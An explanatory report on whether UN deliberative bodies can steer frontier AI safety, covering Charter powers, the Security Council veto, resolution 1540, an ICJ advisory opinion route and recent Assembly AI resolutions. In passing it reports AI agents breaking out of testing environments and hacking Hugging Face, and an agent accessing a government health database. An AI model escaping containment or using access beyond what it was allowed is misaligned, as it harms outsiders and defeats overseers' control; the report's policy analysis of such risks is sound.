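# Can UN deliberative bodies direct frontier AI safety?

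## What are the UN's deliberative bodies, and what would it mean to direct frontier AI?

The United Nations (UN), founded in 1945, has 193 member states. Some of its parts inspect, administer or deliver aid. Others are deliberative bodies, where governments debate a subject and adopt a text about it. The best known are the General Assembly, where every member has a seat, and the Security Council, where fifteen do. A conference of the parties brings together the states that have joined a particular treaty, as the yearly climate summits do. Governments sit in all of these bodies, but the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from a small number of companies, concentrated in two countries. The question is whether governments debating in such forums can change what those companies, and the states that host them, do about safety.

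Governments have taken up the subject of AI very quickly. Each September they send speakers to the Assembly's general debate, several days of speeches on world affairs. At the close of the 2026 debate, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that AI had come up in 128 of 194 speeches, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). The diplomacy organisation Diplo had counted 39 speeches on AI in the 2023 debate, and its newsletter, Digital Watch, attributed that rise mainly to the launch of ChatGPT.

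These counts are rough, and a mention may be a single line in a speech about something else. Rahman also said that more delegations had discussed AI than climate change, which is doubtful. His spokesperson told reporters the next day that more than 60% of speakers had mentioned AI, on preliminary numbers, and that nearly three-quarters had raised climate, according to News' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026). The same article also gives a count of 122 countries that referred to AI. Mentions of AI rose steeply by any of these counts, but they probably didn't exceed mentions of climate.

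### Frontier AI and the dangers that cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse data and operate other software, unlike software built for one job, such as reading X-rays. A model that counts as frontier this year may be ordinary in two years, so a text that named particular models would soon be out of date.

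A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States or DeepSeek in China. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes these two countries as the dominant players in AI development and says they disagree about whether to set international limits on AI or mostly let the market decide. Most governments in the Assembly therefore have no major frontier developer under their own law. They can restrict what a company sells to their citizens, but they have much less say over how it trains and tests a model abroad. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council in September 2026 that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions.

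Two safety concerns give governments a stake in frontier AI even if their countries have no developer. One is misuse, the deliberate use of a model to do harm. The usual worry is that a model could supply skills that an attacker would otherwise have to learn or hire. An attacker might ask it to find a flaw in a hospital's software, or to work out why a dangerous laboratory procedure keeps failing. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France made a similar argument at the Security Council's September meeting. France said that AI makes dual-use expertise, knowledge that serves both peaceful and harmful ends, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The attacker, the developer and the victim may be in three different countries, and a pathogen would spread across borders.

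Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system, and it can happen without a malicious user. The concern is greatest with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, because an agent may pursue its goal by means that nobody authorised. In at least one limited case, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, an example of how a fault at a company in one country can become a problem for another country's government.

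The July attack shows that a developer's containment can fail during testing, before any customer has the product, and that the failure can harm an outsider who took no part in the test. It is not evidence for the larger danger that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described to the Security Council, that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole.

### Who sits in each body, and what it produces

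The General Assembly is the UN's widest forum, and each of its 193 members has one vote. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, designated important questions need a two-thirds majority and others a simple majority, but members negotiate most resolutions informally beforehand and adopt them by consensus, without a vote. Consensus means only that no state formally objects, so a resolution can pass without every state being in favour.

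The General Assembly's formal texts are called resolutions. Most of those it addresses to states are recommendations, which governments can ignore without breaking any law. The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN itself: it approves the budget, elects the Security Council's non-permanent members and can set up new bodies under its own authority. Consensus gives a recommendation some extra weight because, as the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly (GA)* explains, the text is a careful compromise and no state wants to be the one that upsets it by objecting in public. But consensus also gives negotiators a reason to remove anything that would provoke an objection.

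The Security Council is smaller and can do more. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently. The Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, five each year. In 2026 they are Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe will replace five of them in January 2027, as UN Geneva's *Kyrgyzstan wins seat on UN Security Council for first time ever* (2026) reports.

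The Council's main job is to keep international peace and security. Its decisions can legally bind every UN member, including the great majority who had no vote on them, and it can impose sanctions, set up tribunals and authorise the use of force. It also issues weaker texts, and sometimes it meets without adopting anything. A substantive resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it by voting against it. Since 2022 the Assembly has had a standing instruction to meet whenever a permanent member casts a veto, so that member faces a public debate, but the veto stands. The two states that dominate frontier AI development are both permanent members, so the Council can't adopt a binding decision on frontier AI that either of them is determined to stop.

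A conference of the parties (COP) differs in that states choose whether to belong. Its members are the parties to a treaty, meaning those that have agreed to be bound by it. The climate COP belongs to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which has 198 parties, made up of 197 states and the European Union, according to the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *What is COP?*. It first met in 1995 and meets every year unless the parties decide otherwise, according to the UNFCCC's *Conference of the Parties (COP)*. Much of its work is reviewing the reports and emissions inventories that parties submit and assessing what their measures have achieved. It also decides how to carry out the treaty, and from time to time it produces a new agreement that states can choose whether to join.

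The climate COP also decides by consensus, but its rules favour objectors more than the Assembly's do, because the Assembly can vote if consensus fails. Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* recounts that the drafters of the COP's rules meant to allow decisions by a two-thirds majority as a last resort, but the parties never agreed on this. According to SPREP, the Pacific islands' intergovernmental environment programme, that is why every decision still requires consensus.

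States can also leave. Volcovici (2026) reports in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that the United States has officially stayed away from two consecutive UN climate conferences, including COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, though American governors and lawmakers went anyway and promised that their country would return to the Paris Agreement. The US withdrawal from the underlying convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to *United States of America* (2026), the United Nations' formal notice to the treaty's parties. The convention's duties will then no longer apply to the world's second-largest greenhouse gas emitter.

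The UN has no treaty on frontier AI, so it has no COP for it. The climate conferences are relevant because states might copy them, and because they provide three decades of evidence about what regular meetings can get governments to do.

### Six degrees of direction

To direct, in this context, is to cause a developer or a state to act differently. The word suggests command, but a body can influence conduct in much weaker ways, and an argument about whether the UN "matters" for AI often turns out to be about two different strengths of influence. It helps to set them out in order. Take one invented measure, the reporting of serious AI incidents, such as an agent escaping from a test or a model helping someone to attack a power grid. At each degree it would look like this:

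1. Attention: people with power over a subject take it up. Several presidents use their Assembly speeches to ask why developers may keep serious incidents secret.
2. Shared information: participants learn what they could not have found out alone. Three governments circulate accounts of past incidents, and the others now know what to look for.
3. Norm: a common expectation of proper conduct forms, though it binds nobody. The Assembly adopts a resolution recommending that developers report serious incidents within a week.
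4. Pledge: a named actor promises something in particular. Four developers announce that they will meet the one-week limit from January.
5. Legal duty: failure to act becomes unlawful. States join a treaty that obliges each of them to make developers on its territory report.
6. Enforcement: somebody checks, and a breach has a price. Inspectors discover an incident that a developer hid, and its home government fines the company.

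The first four steps work by soft pressure, which is influence without legal force, through publicity, reputation, shared standards and comparison with peers. The steps are ordered by formal strength, which doesn't predict results. A pledge that a company keeps because its customers are watching will do more than a treaty duty that no government applies. A measure also doesn't have to move through the steps one at a time.

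International legal duties of the fifth degree fall on states, and they bind a company only when its own government turns them into domestic law. A binding text on AI incidents would therefore depend at every point on the US and Chinese governments. The first four degrees partly avoid this problem because publicity can affect a company directly, since its staff, investors and customers read the news.

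### The test of influence

Rahman closed the 2026 debate by saying that international cooperation should be measured by whether it changes anything in practice, not by the number of resolutions or meetings. The rest of this report applies a stricter version of that test: did a developer or state act differently, and would it have done so anyway?

The first part is about conduct, such as delaying a release, opening a model to outside testers, passing a law or handing over an incident report. Praising a resolution in a speech or voting for it doesn't count.

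The second part is harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the UN body had stayed silent. Clues include the order of events, the reasons decision-makers gave at the time, and the behaviour of similar companies or states that the UN text did not reach. Suppose a developer starts to publish incident reports a month after the Assembly recommends it. If domestic law already required the reports, the Assembly deserves no credit. But if the company had refused for years, no such law was expected, and its managers cited the resolution when they changed course, the case for UN influence is fairly good. Influence can also be partial, as when a resolution brings forward by a year a change that was coming anyway, or widens it to cover more companies.

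A real episode from September 2026 is similar enough to the invented measure to try the test on. On 22 September the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Assembly that the countries leading in AI must share information on emerging safety risks, as Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) reports. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents around the same time, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The deal does not appear to have been a response to Guterres. Two days before his speech, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had already proposed a mechanism for giving notice of AI incidents with national security implications. The proposal came out of talks between the two governments and was meant for a summit between their presidents, and China's president skipped the Assembly's meeting.

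The deal does not yet meet the first part of the test, because it is still a pledge and conduct will change only when one government notifies the other of an incident. On the second part, the timing rules out the speech as the source of the proposal. The idea may still have reached both governments through the UN, since Guterres had pressed for global governance of AI for years and the Security Council had held its first meeting on AI risks in 2023. But crediting the UN would take some sign that the negotiators got the idea there.

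## What can each body legally require, and of whom?

No UN deliberative body can give OpenAI or DeepSeek an order that a court would enforce. The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, imposes duties on states, and companies aren't parties to it. Whether a government must act on a UN text depends on which body adopted it and under which article of the Charter.

### The Assembly's powers

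Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter let the Assembly take up almost any subject, but only to discuss, study and recommend. Frontier AI fits under most of these articles. Article 10 covers any matter within the Charter's scope. Article 11 covers peace and security, including the principles of disarmament, and lets the Assembly draw the Council's attention to dangerous situations. Article 13 provides for studies and for the development of international law. Article 14 covers the peaceful settlement of situations that may harm the general welfare.

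The Assembly also has to leave some matters to the Council. Article 11 requires it to refer any question of peace and security that calls for action to the Council. Under Article 12, it may not make recommendations about a dispute or situation that the Council is handling, unless the Council asks. Neither rule would stop a general resolution on AI safety, but Article 12 might apply if two states were close to war over a cyberattack by an AI agent and the Council had taken up the crisis.

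Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, General Assembly recommendations on maintaining international peace and security need a two-thirds majority. A government therefore needs fewer votes if it presents AI incidents as a problem of scientific cooperation rather than a danger to peace. States without a frontier developer could reach either majority on their own, and no state has a veto in the Assembly.

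Under Article 22, the Assembly could set up an office to collect accounts of AI incidents. The UN budget would pay for it, and no government could lawfully refuse its share of the cost. But the Assembly can't give the office a power over states that the Assembly itself lacks. The office could ask the US government for a developer's incident records and publish any refusal, but it couldn't require the government to hand them over.

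### The Council's powers, and debates that nobody can veto

The Council's greater power comes from what every state agrees to when it joins the UN. In Article 24, members give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25, they agree to carry out its decisions. The Council also makes recommendations, which are not binding.

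The Council normally imposes measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to peace. Article 39 requires it first to find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as cutting trade or communications. Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of essentially domestic matters, but makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. Article 103 puts duties under the Charter above those under any other international agreement. If the Council ordered a government to pass on a developer's incident report, the government couldn't refuse on the grounds that a trade treaty protects business secrets.

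The veto comes from Article 27, which requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members only for substantive decisions. A procedural decision needs votes from any nine members, so the ten elected members could pass one even if all five permanent members voted against it.

The Charter doesn't define "procedural matter", but its layout gives a good indication of what counts as one. The articles under the heading "Procedure" deal with when and where the Council meets, how it makes its rules, and which non-members may take part in a discussion. None of this obliges a state to do anything outside the meeting room, so the permanent members had less reason to insist on a veto over it. In practice, neither China nor the United States can stop the Council from debating frontier AI if nine members want to. A permanent member that objects must then either respond in public or stay away from the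 debate.

### How the Council began to make general law

For most of its history, the Council used Chapter VII against particular crises. Even the war-crimes tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda dealt with specific threats, according to a 2004 briefing by Chatham House, the London international affairs institute. But seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the fifteen-member Council in effect legislated for every state by adopting resolution 1373, which obliged them all to make the financing of terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' funds. The resolution named no country and had no end date.

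Resolution 1540 did the same for weapons of mass destruction in April 2004. It requires states to pass laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state actors (people or groups acting without a state's lawful authority) and to control the materials used to make these weapons. Existing treaties dealt mainly with governments, and amending them would have taken years of negotiation.

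Ahlström's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* describes how the resolution came about. President George W. Bush called for such a resolution at the General Assembly in September 2003, and the United States then negotiated a text among the five permanent members. Governments left out of the negotiations were unhappy, and some of them got the Council to hold an open meeting in April 2004. Most delegations there supported the draft's substance, but most also had reservations about the Council legislating for all states. Six days later, all fifteen Council members voted for the resolution.

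Objectors to resolution 1540 made both legal and political arguments. Some lawyers held that Chapter VII allows the Council to act only on a specific situation, not on a general danger. Ahlström answers that this limit comes from the Council's past practice, not from the wording of Article 39. There was also doubt about whether a permanent duty to legislate counts as a "measure" under Article 41. He replies that the measures listed there are only examples, and that the Yugoslavia tribunal had accepted a broad reading of the Council's powers. He concludes that nothing in the Charter puts the resolution clearly outside those powers.

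Some lawyers doubt that the Council can impose general limits on weapons outside a particular crisis, because Articles 11 and 26 give the Assembly and the Council only an advisory role in setting such limits. This objection would matter for a resolution on military AI, but it has less force against a rule for general-purpose models, which are not weapons in themselves.

The political objection is harder to answer. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts that India complained that the Council was both writing the rules and monitoring how states followed them, and asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" The sponsors responded by adding wording about cooperation through regional and international organisations, but the Council had still made the rules. Ahlström leaves open whether this kind of lawmaking is legitimate or effective, and suggests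 that the best sign of states' acceptance is how far they implement it.

### What states did about resolution 1540

The Council asked every state to report by 28 October 2004 on what it had done or planned to do. Only about 50 met that deadline, and about 120 had reported by June 2005, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. By November 2025, 185 states had reported and eight had not, according to an official statement to the Council published by the United Nations.

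A report is weak evidence of compliance, because a state can file one made up mostly of plans. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) gives a better measure, the number of steps that states had recorded, such as criminal laws and export controls. That number grew by 7% in the five years to 2016, with large differences between regions and between the three types of weapon. States would probably have passed some of those laws anyway, because other treaties and export-control groups called for many of the same measures.

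The resolution itself is partly to blame. It set no deadline for adopting the required laws, as APLN's *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)* points out. It asks for "appropriate" and "effective" measures, and governments differ on what those are. It has no sanctions or other means of enforcement, according to the Stimson Center, and the experts who support its supervising committee have no agreed mandate to approach a state without an invitation. Even so, the centre finds that reporting has had one practical benefit, which is to make each country's trade, finance and foreign ministries talk to one another about controls that none of them handles alone.

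By March 2026, the committee had no chair, because Council members were still bargaining over who would lead which committee, and only six of its nine experts were in post, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The experts' proposals go ahead only if no committee member objects. The United States wanted to loosen that control and Russia wanted to keep it strict. The United States also complained that one Council member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. So one Council member can hold back the follow-up to a resolution that every member voted for.

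### How a duty reaches a company

Resolution 1540 reaches companies through national law. For example, the Security Council obliges states to control exports of chemicals that can be used to make nerve gas, and a state passes a law that requires a licence to export them. If a manufacturer ships such a chemical without a licence, it breaks the national law and a national court can fine it. It hasn't breached resolution 1540, because the resolution places the duty on its government. If the government never passed the law, the manufacturer has done nothing illegal, and only the government could be in breach of the resolution.

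The Security Council can act more directly through sanctions, because it can name a specific company. The United Nations' *Repertoire of the Practice of the Security Council* describes the committees that manage these measures, which include asset freezes and travel bans. All fifteen Council members sit on each committee, which usually meets in private. Once a committee lists a company, every state must freeze the company's money under its control, and the company's own government must comply even if it disagrees with the rule. The Council has listed trading firms and banks linked to North Korea's weapons programmes in this way.

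National banks and courts freeze the assets, so even this route depends on states. Because the committees also decide by consensus, any of the fifteen members can block a listing, including elected members, which have no veto in the Council itself. The United States would block a listing of OpenAI, and China would block one of DeepSeek. Listing might work against a small developer that sold attack tools to terrorists and had no powerful government behind it. But listing cuts a company off from business and does little to make it test its models more carefully.

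### A resolution on AI incidents, from the first draft to the follow-up

Suppose several elected members of the Security Council propose a Chapter VII resolution requiring states to make frontier developers on their territory report serious incidents to a national authority within a week. States would also have to send a summary to a Council committee.

The sponsors would first need the Security Council to find a threat to the peace. The Charter doesn't define that term, and lawyers accept that the Council has wide discretion over it. *Resolution 1540* (2004) is also a precedent for finding a threat in a general danger, since it opens by calling the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace and security, without mentioning any particular case. But the Council had laid the groundwork for that finding long before 2004. Its members' leaders had used nearly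 the same words in 1992, and the Council had repeated the idea after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

A resolution on AI would need similar preparation, or an event as shocking as the one that produced resolution 1373. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would be a weak basis, because one company's agents hacking another company looks more like a matter for the police. If an agent's cyberattack shut hospitals in several countries, that would be a much stronger basis. The proposal could fail here for political reasons, but the Charter wouldn't prevent it from being adopted.

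The sponsors would also need nine votes, which they could probably find. Most elected members have no frontier developer to protect and would gain information that they can't get today. The reservations raised in 2004 would return, though, and some governments would prefer the Assembly, where they have a vote every year. The sponsors could try to meet this objection with Article 48, which lets the Council require action from only some members. If the duty applied only to states with frontier developers, most countries wouldn't have to pass a law.

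A veto is the most likely way for the resolution to fail. Britain and France might accept it. Russia's position on the 1540 experts suggests that it would at least resist an active committee. The United States and China would be voting on a duty aimed mainly at their own companies, and the summaries would go to thirteen other governments, including rivals. The two already have a narrow deal on AI incidents and may see no reason to share more widely. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, targeted smugglers and terrorists, whom no permanent member wanted to defend in public, whereas frontier developers operate lawfully and their governments value them.

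A veto isn't certain, because in practice an abstention doesn't count as one, even though the Charter calls for "concurring votes". The United States and China might abstain if the draft suited them. They would probably ask for a national security exemption and the right to decide which incidents are serious. With those two changes the resolution could pass, but a developer's home government could keep almost any incident out of the summaries.

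If the resolution did pass, Article 25 would require national governments to carry it out. The US government would probably need Congress to pass a law, and the Council cannot make Congress vote. The Resolution 1540 figures are a poor guide to the effect of an AI resolution. A weapons smuggler can use whichever country has the weakest controls, so the Council needs nearly every state to act. For frontier AI, a handful of states matter most. If 185 states passed reporting laws but the United States and China were among the eight that didn't, the resolution would miss most frontier developers.

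Other governments could fill part of that gap. A state with no developer of its own could require any company that sells a model to its citizens to report serious incidents, and it could cite the resolution as a good answer to complaints that the rule was a disguised trade barrier. But such a rule would cover only products on sale, and in the July case the agents escaped during testing.

The last stage is follow-up. If an agent escaped at an American company and the company hid it, the Council's committee might learn of it from a newspaper a year later. If the committee worked like the one for resolution 1540, its experts would have no mandate to question the US government unless invited to. The Council could give them stronger powers, but that takes a substantive vote, which a permanent member can veto. Punishing the United States for ignoring the resolution would need another such vote,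 so a permanent member that had let the resolution pass could still block the penalty. The committee could do more about a developer in a state without a veto, though few frontier developers are in one.

### Asking the International Court of Justice

The Assembly has one other legal tool, which isn't subject to the veto. Under Article 96, it can ask the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, for an advisory opinion on any legal question. The opinion doesn't bind anyone by itself, but it is useful because it sets out which duties states already have under treaties and customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as law. United Nations University's *Referral of questions of international law to the ICJ* notes that the Assembly asked for an opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence in 2008, when the Council was deadlocked.

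The climate opinion is the best recent example. It began in 2019 with law students on a Pacific island, as Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) recounts. Vanuatu took up the idea and led a campaign among governments. In March 2023 the Assembly sent the question to the Court by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Requesting International Court of Justice Provide Advisory Opinion*. The Court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025.

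The UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026) sets out the Court's finding that states have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the environment, in addition to their duties under the climate treaties. The standard is due diligence, which the Court called stringent. A state must take proper care but does not have to guarantee the result. The duty covers activities within a state's jurisdiction or control, including those of private companies. A state that breaches it commits a wrongful act and may have to stop, promise not to repeat it, and compensate any injured state that can show a sufficiently direct link between the act and the damage.

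That reasoning connects a state's duty to companies without a new treaty. The law firm Jones Day, in *UN General Assembly Backs ICJ Climate Opinion*, reads the opinion to mean that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate emissions effectively. An oil company is still bound only by national law. But its government now has a clearer legal reason to make that law strict, and the company's opponents have an authoritative text to cite in court.

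No government formally objected in 2023 to asking the International Court of Justice about climate change, but governments disagreed when the Assembly followed up in May 2026 on an answer that had consequences. Arab News, in *UN votes to support strong action on climate change*, reports that the United States had tried to get the sponsors to withdraw the follow-up resolution. The Assembly first rejected two proposed amendments, according to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow Up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change*. The resolution then passed by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* lists the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the eight.

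The resolution calls on states to comply with their duties and asks the Secretary-General to report on ways to improve compliance. It also says the report must not imply that any state is responsible for a breach. Climate Rights International, in *UN: Flawed Resolution Affirms Landmark ICJ Climate Opinion* (2026), welcomed the vote but called the resolution flawed because this restriction prevents the report from assessing whether states have complied.

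The Assembly could likewise ask the Court what international law requires of states to prevent serious harm abroad from AI systems that companies develop on their territory. In 1949, in a case about mines in the Corfu Channel, the Court held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. An opinion that applied this rule and a duty of due diligence to AI could give every government an authoritative account of what the United States and China already owe it. No government seems to have publicly proposed such a request.

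The Court would have much less law to draw on for frontier AI than it had for climate, where it could use the climate treaties, the law of the sea and a customary duty specific to the environment. Frontier AI has no treaty of its own, and it isn't clear that the strict standard for environmental harm would apply to a cyberattack or a leak of dangerous knowledge. The 1949 rule also depends on what the state knew, and a government may know very little about a test inside a company. The judges might therefore give an answer too general for a regulator to know what to require, or set the duty lower than the sponsors hoped.

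The Court is also slow. The climate opinion took almost 28 months from the Assembly's request, and about six years from the students' first idea. The Court can set out a lasting principle at that speed, but it would have trouble judging what counts as proper care in testing a model, because the models and tests would have changed before it finished. A state that wanted to enforce the opinion would also need a court with jurisdiction over the other side, and neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court's general jurisdiction over disputes.

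## What has the General Assembly resolved about AI?

The Assembly usually acts through resolutions and seldom turns to the Court. Between March 2024 and August 2025, it adopted four main resolutions on civilian AI, all without a vote. None sets a rule specifically for frontier models.

The verb that opens each operative paragraph of a resolution helps show what it commits anyone to. On the scale UN drafters use, "encourages" is near the bottom, "calls upon" is firmer, and "demands" is about the strongest, but even a demand on a state is only a recommendation. "Decides" and "requests" usually introduce instructions to the UN itself, which its officials have to follow.

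### Four texts on civilian AI

The United States led negotiations on resolution 78/265, the General Assembly's first on AI. The Assembly adopted it on 21 March 2024, and 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored it, according to Associated Press' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* (2024). The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* records the American representative telling the Assembly that the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us". Her examples were mostly misleading election content as a risk, and medical diagnosis and disaster forecasting as benefits.

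The resolution, as quoted by IISD, "encourages" states and other stakeholders to "develop and support regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks". A government with either an AI law or a voluntary code already complies. The firmest paragraph "calls upon" states and others to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The resolution addresses companies mainly as stakeholders and encourages them to obey the law and respect human rights.

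Resolution 78/265 comes closest to addressing frontier safety when it encourages measures to identify, test for and reduce risks before a system goes into use. But it doesn't say who should run the tests, which capabilities they should look for, or what a developer should do if a model fails. A developer could satisfy the resolution with tests of its own choosing. The resolution warns of malicious use in general terms and doesn't discuss loss of control.

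China sponsored the next text, resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with American support. It is about capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries get the computing power, training and expertise to use AI. Associated Press summarises it as urging wealthy countries to close the gap with developing countries and give them equal opportunities to benefit. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase China can cite against American export controls on advanced chips. The resolution makes no safety requests of frontier developers and is not about dangerous capabilities.

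World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a declaration on international cooperation. On the day of adoption, Russia proposed adding a paragraph on non-interference in domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the Pact, including the Compact, without a vote.

The Global Digital Compact covers digital policy in general, and in it governments usually write "we commit". This is politically stronger than "encourages" because they are making promises in their own name, but the Compact isn't a treaty and has no penalties. On AI, the governments committed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and to promote "robust human oversight" of AI systems. Oversight is relevant to loss of control, but the Compact lists it alongside transparency and accountability,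 and no provision calls for developers to show that they can stop a model that misbehaves. The governments also invited companies to endorse the Compact, but companies can decline.

Resolution 79/325, adopted in August 2025 after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica, carried out the promise. It established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts, and the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel is to assess the risks, opportunities and impact of AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, so it can study dangerous capabilities and loss of control. By September 2026 it had published a brief that described the July attack on Hugging Face. But its annual reports are to synthesise existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to enter a company or see unpublished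 test results. Companies can join the Dialogue without making any commitments.

Of the four texts, 79/325 has had the clearest effect, because the Panel and the Dialogue would not exist in their current form without it.

### Why military AI is separate

Resolution 78/265 covers only AI systems "in the non-military domain", and the Global Dialogue is also about civilian AI. Military questions go mainly to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. It is one of six committees in which all 193 members work on drafts before the full Assembly votes. Civilian questions have gone straight to the full Assembly or to the Second Committee, which handles economic and financial matters.

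The split probably made consensus on civilian AI easier, since governments with large armed forces could support the texts without discussing their weapons. But the split doesn't match the technology well. At the opening of the Global Dialogue in July 2026, Guterres warned that "the same models and chips have moved into the battlefield" (Donmez, 2026). For example, a company may train a cyber agent to find flaws in software, and a hospital may then use it for defence and an army for attack.

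The Assembly's resolutions fit frontier safety poorly. The civilian texts treat AI largely as a tool for development. The military texts contain the Assembly's most direct wording on human control, but that wording applies to weapons and the systems around them. It doesn't cover an agent that escapes from a company's test and attacks another company, because that is a civilian matter.

The Netherlands and South Korea introduced the first general resolution on military AI in 2024. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea voted against. The draft encouraged states to address the opportunities and dangers, and called on them to share knowledge with developing countries "on a voluntary basis". It also asked the Secretary-General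 to collect governments' views, focusing on subjects other than autonomous weapons, which states negotiate separately. A UN conference on those weapons ended in November 2026 with only a promise of further talks within two years, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

The full Assembly adopted a follow-up on military AI in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. This time the United States voted no, together with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The follow-up's main decision was to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). These exchanges could not have restricted any weapon.

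### Human control of nuclear weapons

Mexico proposed a more pointed text in 2025, on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. These systems warn of an attack, carry information to leaders and transmit their orders. A false warning from an AI system could leave a president with minutes to decide whether to launch, even if no machine can fire a missile by itself.

The Assembly adopted Mexico's text as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. In it, the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of these systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The United Nations lists France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and North Korea among the nine that voted against. China was not one of the nine, but every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, according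 to RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026).

Several of these governments accept at least part of the principle. France, the United Kingdom and the United States said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed much the same in November 2024. India, also nuclear-armed, told the First Committee in October 2026 that humans should make such decisions, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

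The disagreement therefore seems to be more about who may set the rule and how much it covers. A promise about the decision to launch leaves a government free to use AI in its warning systems, but Resolution 80/23 covers all of command, control and communications, and it comes from a body where most states have no nuclear weapons. Governments that keep these systems secret would also find it hard to prove compliance without revealing how the systems work.

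RSIS still sees value in the resolution because it established a place to keep discussing the human role. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its 81st session, which opened in September 2026 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). In that session's First Committee debate, the United States said that the UN was not the right place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Pakistan pointed out that armed forces already use AI to identify targets.

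### The 81st session: a divided vote and an unfinished fund

The 81st session has produced a close vote on civilian AI, which the earlier texts avoided. Russia proposed a draft on support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The Second Committee approved it on 24 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Brazil, India and China voted in favour. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 and attributes its figures to a UN press release. The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

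The draft affirms the UN's central role in discussing civilian AI. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that it also calls for giving developing countries wider access to the technology and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising it. These demands concern who owns and benefits from frontier AI. Wider access might spread the benefits, but it could also make dangerous capabilities more widely available, and none of these three news accounts mentions a safety condition on that access.

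EconoTimes reported several objections to the draft. The United States complained that it favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before that process had properly begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. A Russian diplomat quoted by CNews said that Western states objected to sharing technology and used tricks to hide this.

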